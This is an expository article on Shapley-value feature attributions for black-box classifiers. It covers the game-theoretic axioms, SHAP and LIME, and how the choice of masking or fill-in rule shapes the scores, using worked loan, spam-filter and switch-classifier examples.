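# Shapley-value explanations of black-box classifiers, and how masking features limits what they can say

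## Explaining a classifier that can only be queried

A Shapley-value explanation divides the credit for one of a classifier's predictions among the parts of the input. The rule for dividing it comes from cooperative game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule in 1951 and published it in 1953 to measure each player's contribution to a game. In machine learning, the players are usually the pieces of information the classifier receives, and the classifier's output is the total divided among them. Computing the explanation only requires running the classifier on chosen inputs, so the method is popular for systems whose workings are secret or too complicated to follow.

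A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a class, such as spam or not spam. The description is a list of input features, each with a value. A loan applicant's features might be income and home ownership, and a photograph's are the brightness values of its pixels. Many classifiers return a number between 0 and 1 for every class, and when these numbers add up to 1 they are predicted probabilities. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) uses a definition that also covers classifiers that return only a class, by treating that result as a 1 for the returned class and a 0 for the rest. An explanation covers the number for only one class, normally the predicted one. Below, f is the classifier, x is the instance, meaning the input whose prediction needs explaining, and f(x) is the number for the chosen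 class.

### What queries permit

A query is one evaluation of f on one complete input. Someone with black-box access can only design inputs, submit them and study the outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), white-box access also includes the classifier's internals, among them its learned weights and its gradients, which show how the output shifts under tiny changes to the input. Casper and colleagues count a neural network's sampling probabilities as "grey-box" information, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, also lists access to log-probabilities separately from black-box access. This distinction hardly matters for a classifier whose ordinary output is a probability, because a query already returns it.

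*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, partly because the system's answers reflect how it would behave in use. Casper and colleagues think this access is far too little. They point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions, and that a black-box explainer can only modify inputs, observe how the outputs change, and attribute the decision to input features on that basis. They add that such attributions are frequently misleading. The two positions are compatible, because each answer to a query is a fact about f, while an explanation is an inference from many such facts and depends on which inputs someone chose to submit.

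### Why anyone wants a score per feature

Štrumbelj and Kononenko open with the example of a passenger on the Titanic. About 32% of passengers survived, but a simple classifier gives this one a 67% chance of survival. According to her scores, being female counts strongly for survival, travelling third class counts against it, and being an adult counts slightly against it. This explanation is local because it concerns one prediction rather than the classifier's general behaviour. It is also post hoc (after the fact) because the explainer takes a finished classifier and works without changing it.

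Doctors are the standard example of people who need such explanations. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a hypothetical classifier that predicts flu, with an explanation that lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with medical knowledge and decide whether to act on the prediction. Explanations can also reveal that a classifier is right for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. The scores for a single post showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which belong to message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism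 class.

Lenders also have a legal reason to explain their decisions. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) states in its official interpretation of the federal rule on credit notices that a creditor must disclose the principal reasons for turning down an application. A ranked list of feature scores looks like a natural source for those reasons. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that a Colorado law taking effect on 1 January 2027 will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan. This requirement differs from the CFPB's because a list of data doesn't show which items affected the decision.

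In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish attribution from interpretability and causal analysis. Attribution splits one prediction into a number per feature, while they treat interpretability as a property of the model itself. A high score for income on a loan decision describes the classifier's output relative to some reference. It does not imply that a raise would have got the applicant the loan, much less that income makes people repay.

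### Dividing what a coalition earns

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a function v that assigns a number to every subset of N. Each subset S is called a coalition, and v(S) is what its members can earn together without the other players. The empty coalition earns 0. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up that day.

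Suppose there are three employees, a, b and c. Alone, a earns 10, b earns 20 and c earns nothing. Together, a and b earn 50, which is 20 more than the sum of their separate earnings. Adding c never changes the total, so a and c earn 10, b and c earn 20, and all three earn 50. How should they split the 50?

Paying each employee what they would earn alone gives 10, 20 and 0, which leaves 20 unpaid. Paying each what the company would lose without them gives 30, 40 and 0, a total of 70, which is 20 more than the company has. The extra 20 that a and b produce only as a pair goes to neither of them under the first scheme and to both under the second.

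Shapley's solution is to let the players arrive one at a time and credit each with the rise in earnings at the moment of arrival. That amount depends on who is already there, so one averages over every possible order. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". With three players there are six orders:

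| Order of arrival | a adds | b adds | c adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| a, c, b | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| b, a, c | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| b, c, a | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| c, a, b | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 20 | 30 | 0 |

The Shapley values are 20, 30 and 0. As a formula, with O running over all n! orders and Pre(i, O) standing for the players who arrive before i in the order O, player i's value is

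$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{O}\Bigl(v(\mathrm{Pre}(i,O)\cup\{i\}) - v(\mathrm{Pre}(i,O))\Bigr)$$

Many orders repeat the same calculation. If the players already present are the set S, they can have arrived in |S|! different orders, and the players still to come can follow in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, with no effect on what i adds. Grouping those orders together gives the subset form, the one that most papers print:

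$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Bigl(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\Bigr)$$

Player a can join the empty coalition, {b}, {c} or {b, c}. These have weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and a adds 10, 30, 10 and 30 to them, so the weighted sum is again 20. Computing it requires v for all 2ⁿ coalitions, which is eight for three players and more than a billion for thirty.

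Why this average and not some other? Štrumbelj and Kononenko state the usual justification as four axioms:

- Efficiency: the players' shares add up to v(N), the earnings of the full group.
- Symmetry: if two players add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them, they receive equal shares.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives 0.
- Additivity: if two games with the same players are added together, coalition by coalition, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of the shares in the separate games.

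The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. Shapley's 1953 paper, *A value for n-person games*, has only three because a single condition covers both efficiency and dummy, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*.

The company example shows why the axioms allow only one division. Its game is the sum of three simpler games: one pays 10 whenever a is present, one pays 20 whenever b is present, and one pays 20 only when both are present. In the first game, b and c are dummies and get 0, so by efficiency a gets the whole 10. Similarly, b gets the whole 20 in the second. In the third, c gets 0, and a and b are interchangeable, so they get 10 each. Additivity then forces the totals of 20, 30 and 0. The same argument works for every cooperative game, because each is a sum of games like these, though some may have negative amounts. Instead of starting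 from the axioms, Štrumbelj and Kononenko define a group's interaction as whatever its smaller subgroups do not account for, split each interaction equally among the group's members, and prove that the totals are Shapley values.

Shapley wrote his axioms for players with interests. Features such as pixels have no claim to fair treatment, so the axioms need a different defence here. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give one for the first three. Efficiency puts scores on a common scale, so users can compare them across instances and classifiers. Symmetry gives equal scores to feature values with identical influence, and dummy gives 0 to a feature with none. Štrumbelj and Kononenko offer little defence of additivity, although the uniqueness argument depends on it.

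Shapley values are also unique only once v is fixed. Two people who assign different numbers to the coalitions will get different Shapley values, and the axioms don't determine which are right. For a company, we could at least in principle observe the profit on days when someone stays at home. This is harder for a classifier, which, as Chen and colleagues stress, is not a cooperative game, because it takes a complete list of feature values where a game takes a set of players. Somebody has to supply a value function v(S), meant to be the classifier's output when only the features in S are known. With no features known, its value is typically an average output and not 0, so the scores add up to the difference between f(x) and that average.

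### From game theory to SHAP

Štrumbelj and Kononenko adopted the Shapley value to fix a flaw in earlier general-purpose explainers, which hid one feature at a time and recorded how far the prediction moved. In the expression "1 OR 1", hiding either value alone leaves the result certainly true, so both values score 0 and the scores don't explain why the result is true. Their method instead considers every subset, including the one where both values are hidden. A person who knows neither value would put the chance of "true" at 3/4, and a person who knows at least one would put it at 1. The Shapley value splits this rise of 1/4 evenly, giving 1/8 to each value.

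Their 2009 version retrained the classifier on each subset of features. The 2010 method works on the finished classifier and estimates the full sum by sampling. They also argued that a method that fits any classifier is practical, because a hospital or a bank can replace its model with a better one of another type without its staff having to learn a new kind of explanation.

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, computes feature scores differently. It generates altered versions of the instance, queries the classifier on them, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. The model's coefficients are the scores. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP ("SHapley Additive exPlanations") and showed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the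 same form, a constant plus one number for each feature present. They proved that, within this form, only Shapley values have three properties they considered desirable. The first two are that the explanation matches the output f(x) and that missing features score zero. The third, consistency, is that a feature's score must not fall if the classifier changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every context. The proof uses a 1985 result by the economist H. Peyton Young. LIME's original weights do not guarantee these properties, but KernelSHAP uses the same kind of regression with weights that make it return Shapley values.

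SHAP made the approach popular. By 2022, Chen and colleagues had counted 24 distinct algorithms, which differ in how they remove features and handle the number of coalitions. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still ranks Shapley values among the most popular approaches to explainability. Different explainers can still give different results for the same prediction. One comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, cited by Sarpong and Commey, found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between such explanations. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. This applies to Shapley values despite the uniqueness theorem, because the theorem leaves so much to the choice of v.

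### Explanation languages and a loan example

Before computing any scores, someone has to choose the set of things an explanation can score, or its explanation language (a description, not a standard technical term). Ribeiro and colleagues similarly distinguish a model's features from the "interpretable representation" in which an explanation is written. A text classifier may work on word embeddings, long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, while its explanation scores words. For images, they score super-pixels, which are contiguous patches of similar colour. They concede that a language can be too limited to explain a prediction. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, the presence or absence of patches cannot explain the label, because the tint is not in any particular patch.

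The simplest explanation language is the list of input features, but even this can cause considerable problems, as a very small classifier can show. A lender records two features for each of ten past applicants. A is 1 for a high income and 0 otherwise, and B is 1 for a homeowner and 0 otherwise.

| Applicants | A (high income) | B (owns a home) | Classifier's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 (approve) |
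| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 (refuse) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (approve) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 (refuse) |

The classifier approves exactly when A = 1 and does not use B. Someone with only black-box access sees the outputs but not this rule. Four of the five homeowners have high incomes, so B still carries information about A. Five of the ten applicants get a 1, so the average output is 0.5. The applicant whose approval needs explaining has a high income and owns a home, so A = 1, B = 1 and f(x) = 1.

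## How masking turns a classifier into a game

The loan game has four coalitions: no features, A alone, B alone, and both together. The classifier only accepts complete inputs, so f(x) = 1 gives only v({A, B}). An explainer has to construct the other three values by querying f on complete inputs that stand in for incomplete ones.

### From a mask to a number

The explainer first chooses the players, here the two input features. It then writes each coalition as a mask, a list with a 1 for every present player and a 0 for every absent one, so {A} becomes (1, 0). Since f doesn't accept masks, a function that Lundberg and Lee call hₓ turns each mask into a complete input. The subscript is there because present features keep their values from the instance x, so the same mask produces different inputs for different applicants. A mask of all ones gives back x.

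What hₓ does with a zero depends on the data and the method. When LIME explains a classifier that works on word counts, a 1 keeps a word's original count and a 0 sets it to zero. For images, a 1 leaves a super-pixel alone and a 0 replaces it with an average of neighbouring pixels. Each mask then produces one input and costs one query. Other methods give the absent features many different values in turn, query f on every resulting input, and average the outputs. If z is the mask for S and r₁, …, rₘ are the m sets of fill-in values, then

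$$v(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} f\bigl(h_x(z, r_k)\bigr)$$

Suppose the fill-in values for the loan applicant come from the lender's ten records, regardless of what the present features are:

| Coalition | Mask | Inputs to query | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | the ten records as they are | 0.5 |
| {A} | (1, 0) | A = 1, with B from each record | 1 |
| {B} | (0, 1) | B = 1, with A from each record | 0.5 |
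| {A, B} | (1, 1) | A = 1, B = 1 | 1 |

The Shapley values are 0.5 for A and 0 for B, which matches the classifier's rule. Other ways of filling in the masked features can give different values.

The value v({B}) = 0.5 is the average of the classifier's outputs on ten queries about applicants who own homes and have various incomes. The classifier never returns 0.5 for any one applicant. The averaging has to come after the queries. Lundberg and Lee show that one can fill the gaps with average feature values instead, but only by assuming that the model is linear. Here, this would mean querying the classifier about an applicant whose high-income feature is set to one half.

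Retraining avoids fill-ins. For each coalition S, one trains a separate classifier on the features in S and takes its output for the instance as v(S). Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2009 method did this, as did an older method for linear models that Lundberg and Lee call Shapley regression values. Retraining requires up to 2ⁿ classifiers, as well as the original training data and procedure, which someone who can only query the classifier doesn't have.

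Retraining also measures how useful a feature is to someone building a classifier, rather than how an existing classifier responds to masking. The lender's classifier ignores home ownership. But if the lender's training labels matched the outputs in its table, a classifier trained on B alone would learn to favour homeowners, because four of the five have the label "approve".

### Three choices behind each explanation

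Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that 26 explanation methods share the same basic design. Each one simulates the removal of features, and each requires three choices: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise each feature's influence. Covert and colleagues also built more than 60 new methods by mixing and matching these choices. A few of the existing ones look like this:

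| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2009 | separate models | prediction | Shapley value |
| KernelSHAP | values drawn regardless of the present features | prediction | Shapley value |
| LIME for images | default values | prediction | coefficients of an additive model |
| Occlusion | zeros | prediction | effect of removing one feature |
| LossSHAP | values drawn given the present features | error on one prediction | Shapley value |
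| Permutation test | values drawn regardless of the present features | error over a dataset | effect of removing one feature |

Occlusion, for example, scores a feature by v(N) − v(N∖{i}). This takes little compute but has the "1 OR 1" problem, where either of two features is enough to produce the prediction, so both score zero. When two explanations of the same prediction disagree, the cause could be in any of the three columns, and Shapley's axioms concern only the last.

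### Probability, log-odds, label or loss

A classifier's "prediction" can still mean several things. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) uses the probability of the predicted class. Sarpong and Commey use the logit, the score a classifier computes before converting it to a probability. With two classes, the logit is the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), which anyone can calculate from a returned probability p. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses the predicted label, coded as 0 or 1. LossSHAP uses the loss, a measure of error that is often the negative natural log of the correct class's probability.

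The choice can change which feature comes out ahead. Suppose a spam filter reads a message containing "prize", "urgent" and "click", and the mask deletes absent words, so each coalition takes one query:

| Words present | Probability of spam |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| prize | 0.20 |
| urgent | 0.40 |
| click | 0.40 |
| prize, urgent | 0.60 |
| prize, click | 0.99 |
| urgent, click | 0.90 |
| all three | 0.99 |

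The same eight queries give four different games. In the label game, v is 1 when the probability is above 0.5. In the loss game, the true label is spam and v is the negative loss, so a positive score means the word reduces the loss.

| Behaviour | prize | urgent | click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.195 | 0.250 | 0.445 |
| Log-odds | 2.04 | 1.33 | 3.42 |
| Label | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Reduction in loss | 0.48 | 0.78 | 1.03 |

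"Urgent" ranks above "prize" when the Shapley values are computed from probability or loss, but below it when they are computed from log-odds. This reversal comes mostly from probabilities near 1. Adding "prize" to "urgent" and "click" raises the probability by only 0.09, from 0.90 to 0.99, but raises the odds from 9 to 99. When the values are computed from the label, all three words tie because any two of them are enough to cross the threshold and no single word is.

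None of these is right for every purpose. Probability is the number users see. Log-odds suit classifiers such as logistic regression, in which each feature adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. But they become infinite when a classifier returns exactly 0 or 1, as the lender's does. The label suits someone who only cares about the decision. The loss requires the correct class, which isn't yet known for a new case, and it explains the classifier's accuracy instead of its output. If the message were legitimate, words that push the filter towards spam would increase the error and get negative scores.

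### What the uniqueness theorem settles

Once someone has chosen the players, the fill-in rule and the behaviour, nobody can adjust the division to favour a feature. This is an advantage over LIME, whose weights are a matter of judgement. But Lundberg and Lee state their uniqueness theorem only "for a given simplified input mapping" hₓ, and the theorem doesn't show how to choose among the four spam games.

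Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) point out in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that the case for using Shapley values as explanations is purely axiomatic, with no proof that the scores capture any property related to explanation. The main objections to Shapley explanations concern properties that people expect the scores to have.

### Redundant features and additivity

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) shows that scores can depend on whether a duplicate feature counts as a player. Suppose two independent features, A and B, each equal 1 half the time, and a classifier returns 1 only when both are 1. For the instance A = B = 1, the expected output v is 1/4 with nothing known, 1/2 with either feature known, and 1 with both known, so each feature scores 3/8. If C, an exact copy of B, is added as a player and the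 fill-in rule keeps C equal to B, A's score rises to 5/12, while B and C get 1/6 each, or 1/3 together.

The classifier's outputs haven't changed for any case that can occur. If B were a protected characteristic and C a perfect stand-in for it, two fairness audits could produce different scores for what is effectively the same classifier. This problem depends on the fill-in rule, because a rule that ignores the link between B and C gives an unused copy a score of 0. One proposed fix counts only the orders in which causes are added before their effects. It gives up the symmetry axiom and requires causal knowledge that may not be available.

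Kumar and colleagues also question additivity, the axiom that Štrumbelj and Kononenko barely defended. They quote a game theory textbook's description of it as "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Dropping additivity would allow other rules, such as an equal split among all features that aren't dummies. That rule would be useless for a linear model because it would give a feature with a huge effect the same score as one with a tiny effect. Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity prevents this.

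One criticism of Shapley values is that they can give two features equal scores even when changing one affects the output far more than changing the other. Suppose f multiplies two independent features that both average 0, and the instance is (10, 0.1). The output is 1, but the expected output v is 0 for every smaller coalition, so each feature scores 0.5. Yet adding 0.1 to the second feature doubles the output, while adding 0.1 to the first raises it by 1%. The equal split is a reasonable description of what happens when a feature goes missing, because losing either one takes the expected output to 0, but it is a poor guide to which feature someone should change.

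A feature can even get a positive score when increasing it would lower the output. Kumar and colleagues take f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a standard normal distribution. The average output is 0, and someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so x, the only feature, scores +2. This person might try to raise x further, but that would lower the output, which is already at its maximum.

### What the scores can't reveal about nearby inputs

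In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general result of this kind. They consider a user who sees only the scores and wants to know how the output behaves near x, for instance whether it rises or falls as a feature increases. They treat this as a test whose sensitivity and specificity are the guaranteed rates of correct answers when the output behaves in one way or the other. For any complete and linear attribution method, the two rates add up to at most 1, so the combined guarantee is no better than a coin flip's.

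A method is complete if it satisfies the efficiency axiom, with the average output computed over some reference data. Linear here means that when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP satisfies both conditions.

The proof is easiest to follow with one feature. Completeness means the score must equal f(x) minus the average output. One can keep f the same near x and change it elsewhere until the average, and so the score, takes any chosen value. A function that rises at x and another that falls there can therefore have the same score.

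This argument applies only when the feature has more than a few possible values, some reference data lies outside the neighbourhood of x, and the family of models is sufficiently flexible, as ordinary neural networks are. The theorem does not cover the loan example because the features in that example have only two values.

The theorem is a worst-case result, so attributions could be more reliable on real classifiers. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could identify which way to move a feature and whether they could identify if the output was sensitive to it. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and gradient-based methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image experiments used an approximation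 that masks groups of pixels, so they don't show whether exact Shapley values would also fail.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering questions like these by querying the model directly, changing a feature and checking whether the output changes. They calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to detect, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, whether small changes to ten features move the output by more than 1%, provided the output can't change too abruptly. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, but the method requires only black-box access and directly tests what the user wants to know.

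### Different games with the same scores

People also use Shapley values to rank features, for example to find a few that preserve most of a prediction. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, judge a ranking by adding players in that order and summing v after each addition. A good ranking reaches high values early. Here are two small games in which the Shapley values are the same but the best rankings differ:

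| Coalition | Additive game | Altered game |
|---|---|---|
| {a} | 3 | 1 |
| {b} | 2 | 2 |
| {c} | 1 | 1 |
| {a, b} | 5 | 5 |
| {a, c} | 4 | 4 |
| {b, c} | 3 | 1 |
| {a, b, c} | 6 | 6 |

The Shapley values of a, b and c are 3, 2 and 1 in both games. In the additive game, the order a, b, c has the highest total, 3 + 5 + 6 = 14. In the altered game, that order totals 12, while b, a, c totals 13.

Li and colleagues prove that this can happen in any game with at least three players. All possible orders can be divided into two or more groups so that, for any group, one can change the game to put every best order in that group without changing the game's Shapley values. They also give two four-player games where the Shapley ranking is the best possible in each game but the worst possible in their sum.

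They blame linearity, which includes additivity, and propose methods that drop both linearity and efficiency. These methods fit an additive function to v as closely as possible and use its coefficients as scores. Their experiments suggest that this can improve rankings. But a game has 2ⁿ values and an explanation has only n scores, so any such method will give the same scores to many different games. The choice of method therefore depends on which differences between games matter to the user.

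### Credit for irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva's objection is about individual predictions. They call a set of features sufficient if keeping those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

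One of their classifiers has three yes/no features and works like a switch. If x₁ = 1, the output equals x₂, and if x₁ = 0, the output equals x₃. They define v(S) as the average output over all inputs that agree with the instance on S, counting every input equally:

| Coalition | v for instance (1, 0, 1) | v for instance (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {x₁} | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {x₂} | 1/4 | 3/4 |
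| {x₃} | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| {x₁, x₂} | 0 | 1 |
| {x₁, x₃} | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {x₂, x₃} | 1/2 | 1 |
| all three | 0 | 1 |

For (1, 0, 1), the switch selects x₂, so the output is 0. The only minimal sufficient set is {x₁, x₂}, which makes x₃ irrelevant. But x₃ adds 1/4 when it joins either the empty coalition (weight 1/3) or {x₂} (weight 1/6). It adds nothing to the other two coalitions, so its Shapley value is 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8. The values for x₁ and x₂ are −1/4 and −3/8.

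For (1, 1, 1), the minimal sufficient sets are {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃}, so all three features are relevant. Yet x₁ scores 0 because it raises v by 1/4 when it joins {x₂} and lowers v by 1/4 when it joins {x₃}, and the two changes cancel out. The other scores are 3/8 for x₂ and 1/8 for x₃.

Huang and Marques-Silva found a four-feature classifier in which both problems affect the same prediction, and another in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score. They prove that such classifiers exist for arbitrarily large numbers of features. The proof doesn't show how common the problems are in practice. For four features, their lower bound guarantees that an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score in about 250 of the 65,536 possible functions, and the guaranteed share shrinks rapidly as features are added.

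None of these results violates Shapley's axioms. The dummy axiom gives 0 to a feature that adds nothing to any coalition, but x₃ adds something when the position of the switch is unknown. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that Štrumbelj and Kononenko promised a score of 0 for a feature with no influence on the prediction, and most readers would take that to cover x₃.

### Two replies

Camburu and colleagues had already argued that Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets give different information about a prediction. They imagine a film-review classifier that returns 0.7 for reviews containing "nice", 0.6 for those containing "good" but not "nice", and 0 for those containing neither. For a review with both words, the minimal sufficient set is just "nice", while the Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". The set correctly identifies the word that determined the output. The Shapley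 values reflect that "good" would have kept the output high if "nice" had been missing, but they don't show whether the classifier needed both words. Camburu and colleagues suggest using the two together.

On this view, the 1/8 for x₃ is a correct average over situations in which some features are unknown. This convincingly defends the mathematics, but the score can still mislead a reader who takes it to describe this one prediction, in which x₃ made no difference.

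The other reply came from the critics themselves. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed" and suggests that the calculation includes coalitions it should leave out. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) attributes the problem entirely to the value function and keeps the Shapley value. Its main proposal sets v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and to 0 otherwise, much like a vote in which a coalition either has enough support to win or doesn't.

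With this value function, the switch classifier's scores for (1, 0, 1) become 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so x₃ gets no credit. For (1, 1, 1) they become 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, so x₁ gets some credit. Létoffé and colleagues prove that under this definition a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. The scores also don't depend on which numbers stand for the classes. *The Explanation Game* (2025) uses the same value function and likewise attributes the earlier flaws solely to the old value function.

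Létoffé and colleagues also tried a milder change that works with existing SHAP software. They replaced f with a function that returns 1 when the predicted class matches the original prediction and 0 otherwise. On six small decision trees with 112 possible instances in total, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 cases, and the modified version never did. But if a classifier's outputs are already 0 and 1, this change at most reverses the signs of the scores, so x₁ in the switch example would still get 0.

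Under the stricter value function, scores are never negative, so an explanation can no longer include evidence against a prediction, such as the absence of fatigue in the flu example. The function also doesn't distinguish a coalition that preserves the prediction in 99.9% of cases from one that hardly affects it, since both get 0.

It is also much harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that the calculation is NP-hard even for some classifiers whose ordinary Shapley values take only polynomial time. With black-box access, one contrary output shows that a coalition isn't sufficient, but confirming that it is sufficient means checking every possible completion. With 20 absent yes/no features, that takes more than a million queries for a single coalition. Some completions combine values that never occur together in practice, and a different output on just one of these reduces the coalition's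 value from 1 to 0.

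## What is put in place of a removed feature

The loan applicant's high income (A) scored 0.5 and home ownership (B) scored 0 when the explainer filled masked features with values from the lender's ten records. Other fill-in rules give different scores for the same applicant and classifier. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) reviews the three most popular: a fixed baseline, values drawn regardless of the unmasked features (marginal), and values drawn given the unmasked features (conditional). The marginal rule has two versions. Causal rules are also available, but they require knowledge of how the features affect one another.

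In the formulas below, x_S are the instance's values for the present features, S̄ is the set of absent features, r is a reference input, and X is a record drawn at random from the data.

| Fill-in rule | v(S) | What it requires | What v(S) describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | $f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$ | one reference input | the output when absent features take the reference values |
| Product of marginals | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$, with each absent feature drawn separately | a list of values for each feature | the average output when absent features vary independently |
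| Joint marginal | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$, with all absent features drawn from one record | a sample of complete records | the average output when absent features vary together, as they do in the data |
| Conditional | $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S]$ | enough records to estimate how features depend on each other | the average output for real cases that share the present values |
| Causal | $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S = x_S)]$ | data and a causal graph | the average output if someone changed these features in the world |

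The notation do(…) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. It means that someone sets the features to these values instead of observing them.

Many papers call the joint marginal rule "interventional". *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2021) calls the resulting scores "off-manifold", because the filled-in inputs can lie far from any real data, and calls conditional scores "on-manifold". Another variant draws every absent feature uniformly from its possible values, as Huang and Marques-Silva did for their switch classifier, so it requires only the range of each feature.

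### The loan scores under each rule

The classifier approves exactly when A = 1, and the applicant has A = 1 and B = 1.

| Fill-in rule | v(none) | v({A}) | v({B}) | v({A, B}) | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Baseline (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Product of marginals | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Joint marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
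| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Causal, if A affects B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Causal, if B affects A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

A baseline explanation compares an input with one particular case. If that case is a low-income renter, the explanation attributes the applicant's approval entirely to income. If it is a high-income renter, who would also get the loan, there is no difference in outcome to explain and both scores are 0.

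This dependence on the baseline can be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, suggest explaining an applicant's rejection with a baseline of the same age. Age then gets a score of 0, and all the credit goes to things the applicant can change, such as getting a high school diploma. They concede that there is often no obvious baseline. One can then average the scores from many baselines, which gives the same result as the joint marginal rule. Of the lender's ten records, the five with low incomes give scores of (1, 0) as baselines and the five with high incomes give (0, 0), so the average is (0.5, 0).

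The two marginal rules give the same result here only because the classifier uses a single feature. Suppose another lender approves only homeowners with high incomes. When neither feature is known, the joint marginal rule gives 0.4, the share of records with both features. The product of marginals gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because it treats the features as independent even though high earners tend to own homes. For an applicant with both, each feature scores 0.3 under the joint rule and 0.375 under the product rule. Sundararajan and Najmi use a similar example to show that the two rules differ.

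The conditional rule gives home ownership (B) a score of 0.15, even though changing B in a query never changes the classifier's output. The rule computes v({B}) by averaging the output over the five homeowners in the records. Four have high incomes and get approved, so v({B}) = 0.8. B therefore adds 0.3 when it joins the empty coalition and nothing when it joins A, and the average is 0.15. This credit comes entirely from the correlation between home ownership and income in the records.

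If the two features always matched, the conditional rule would give them 0.25 each, so the unused feature, B, would get as much credit as the only feature the classifier uses. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, work through this case and explain that it is consistent with Shapley's dummy axiom because B changes v under the conditional rule, even though it never changes f.

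*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) reserves the word "causal" for scores that take account of real-world causal relationships between features, and uses Pearl's do-calculus to compute them. If high incomes help people buy homes, giving someone a home leaves their income unchanged, so v({B}) stays at 0.5. If owning a home instead raised people's incomes, v({B}) would be 0.8. The ten records are equally compatible with both causal directions, so choosing between the two sets of scores requires information from outside the data.

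A causal graph also makes it possible to compute asymmetric Shapley values, which add causes before effects and are the proposed fix for duplicate features. If B affected A, the only permitted order would be B, then A. With the conditional values above, B would score 0.3 and A 0.2, so the unused feature would get the higher score.

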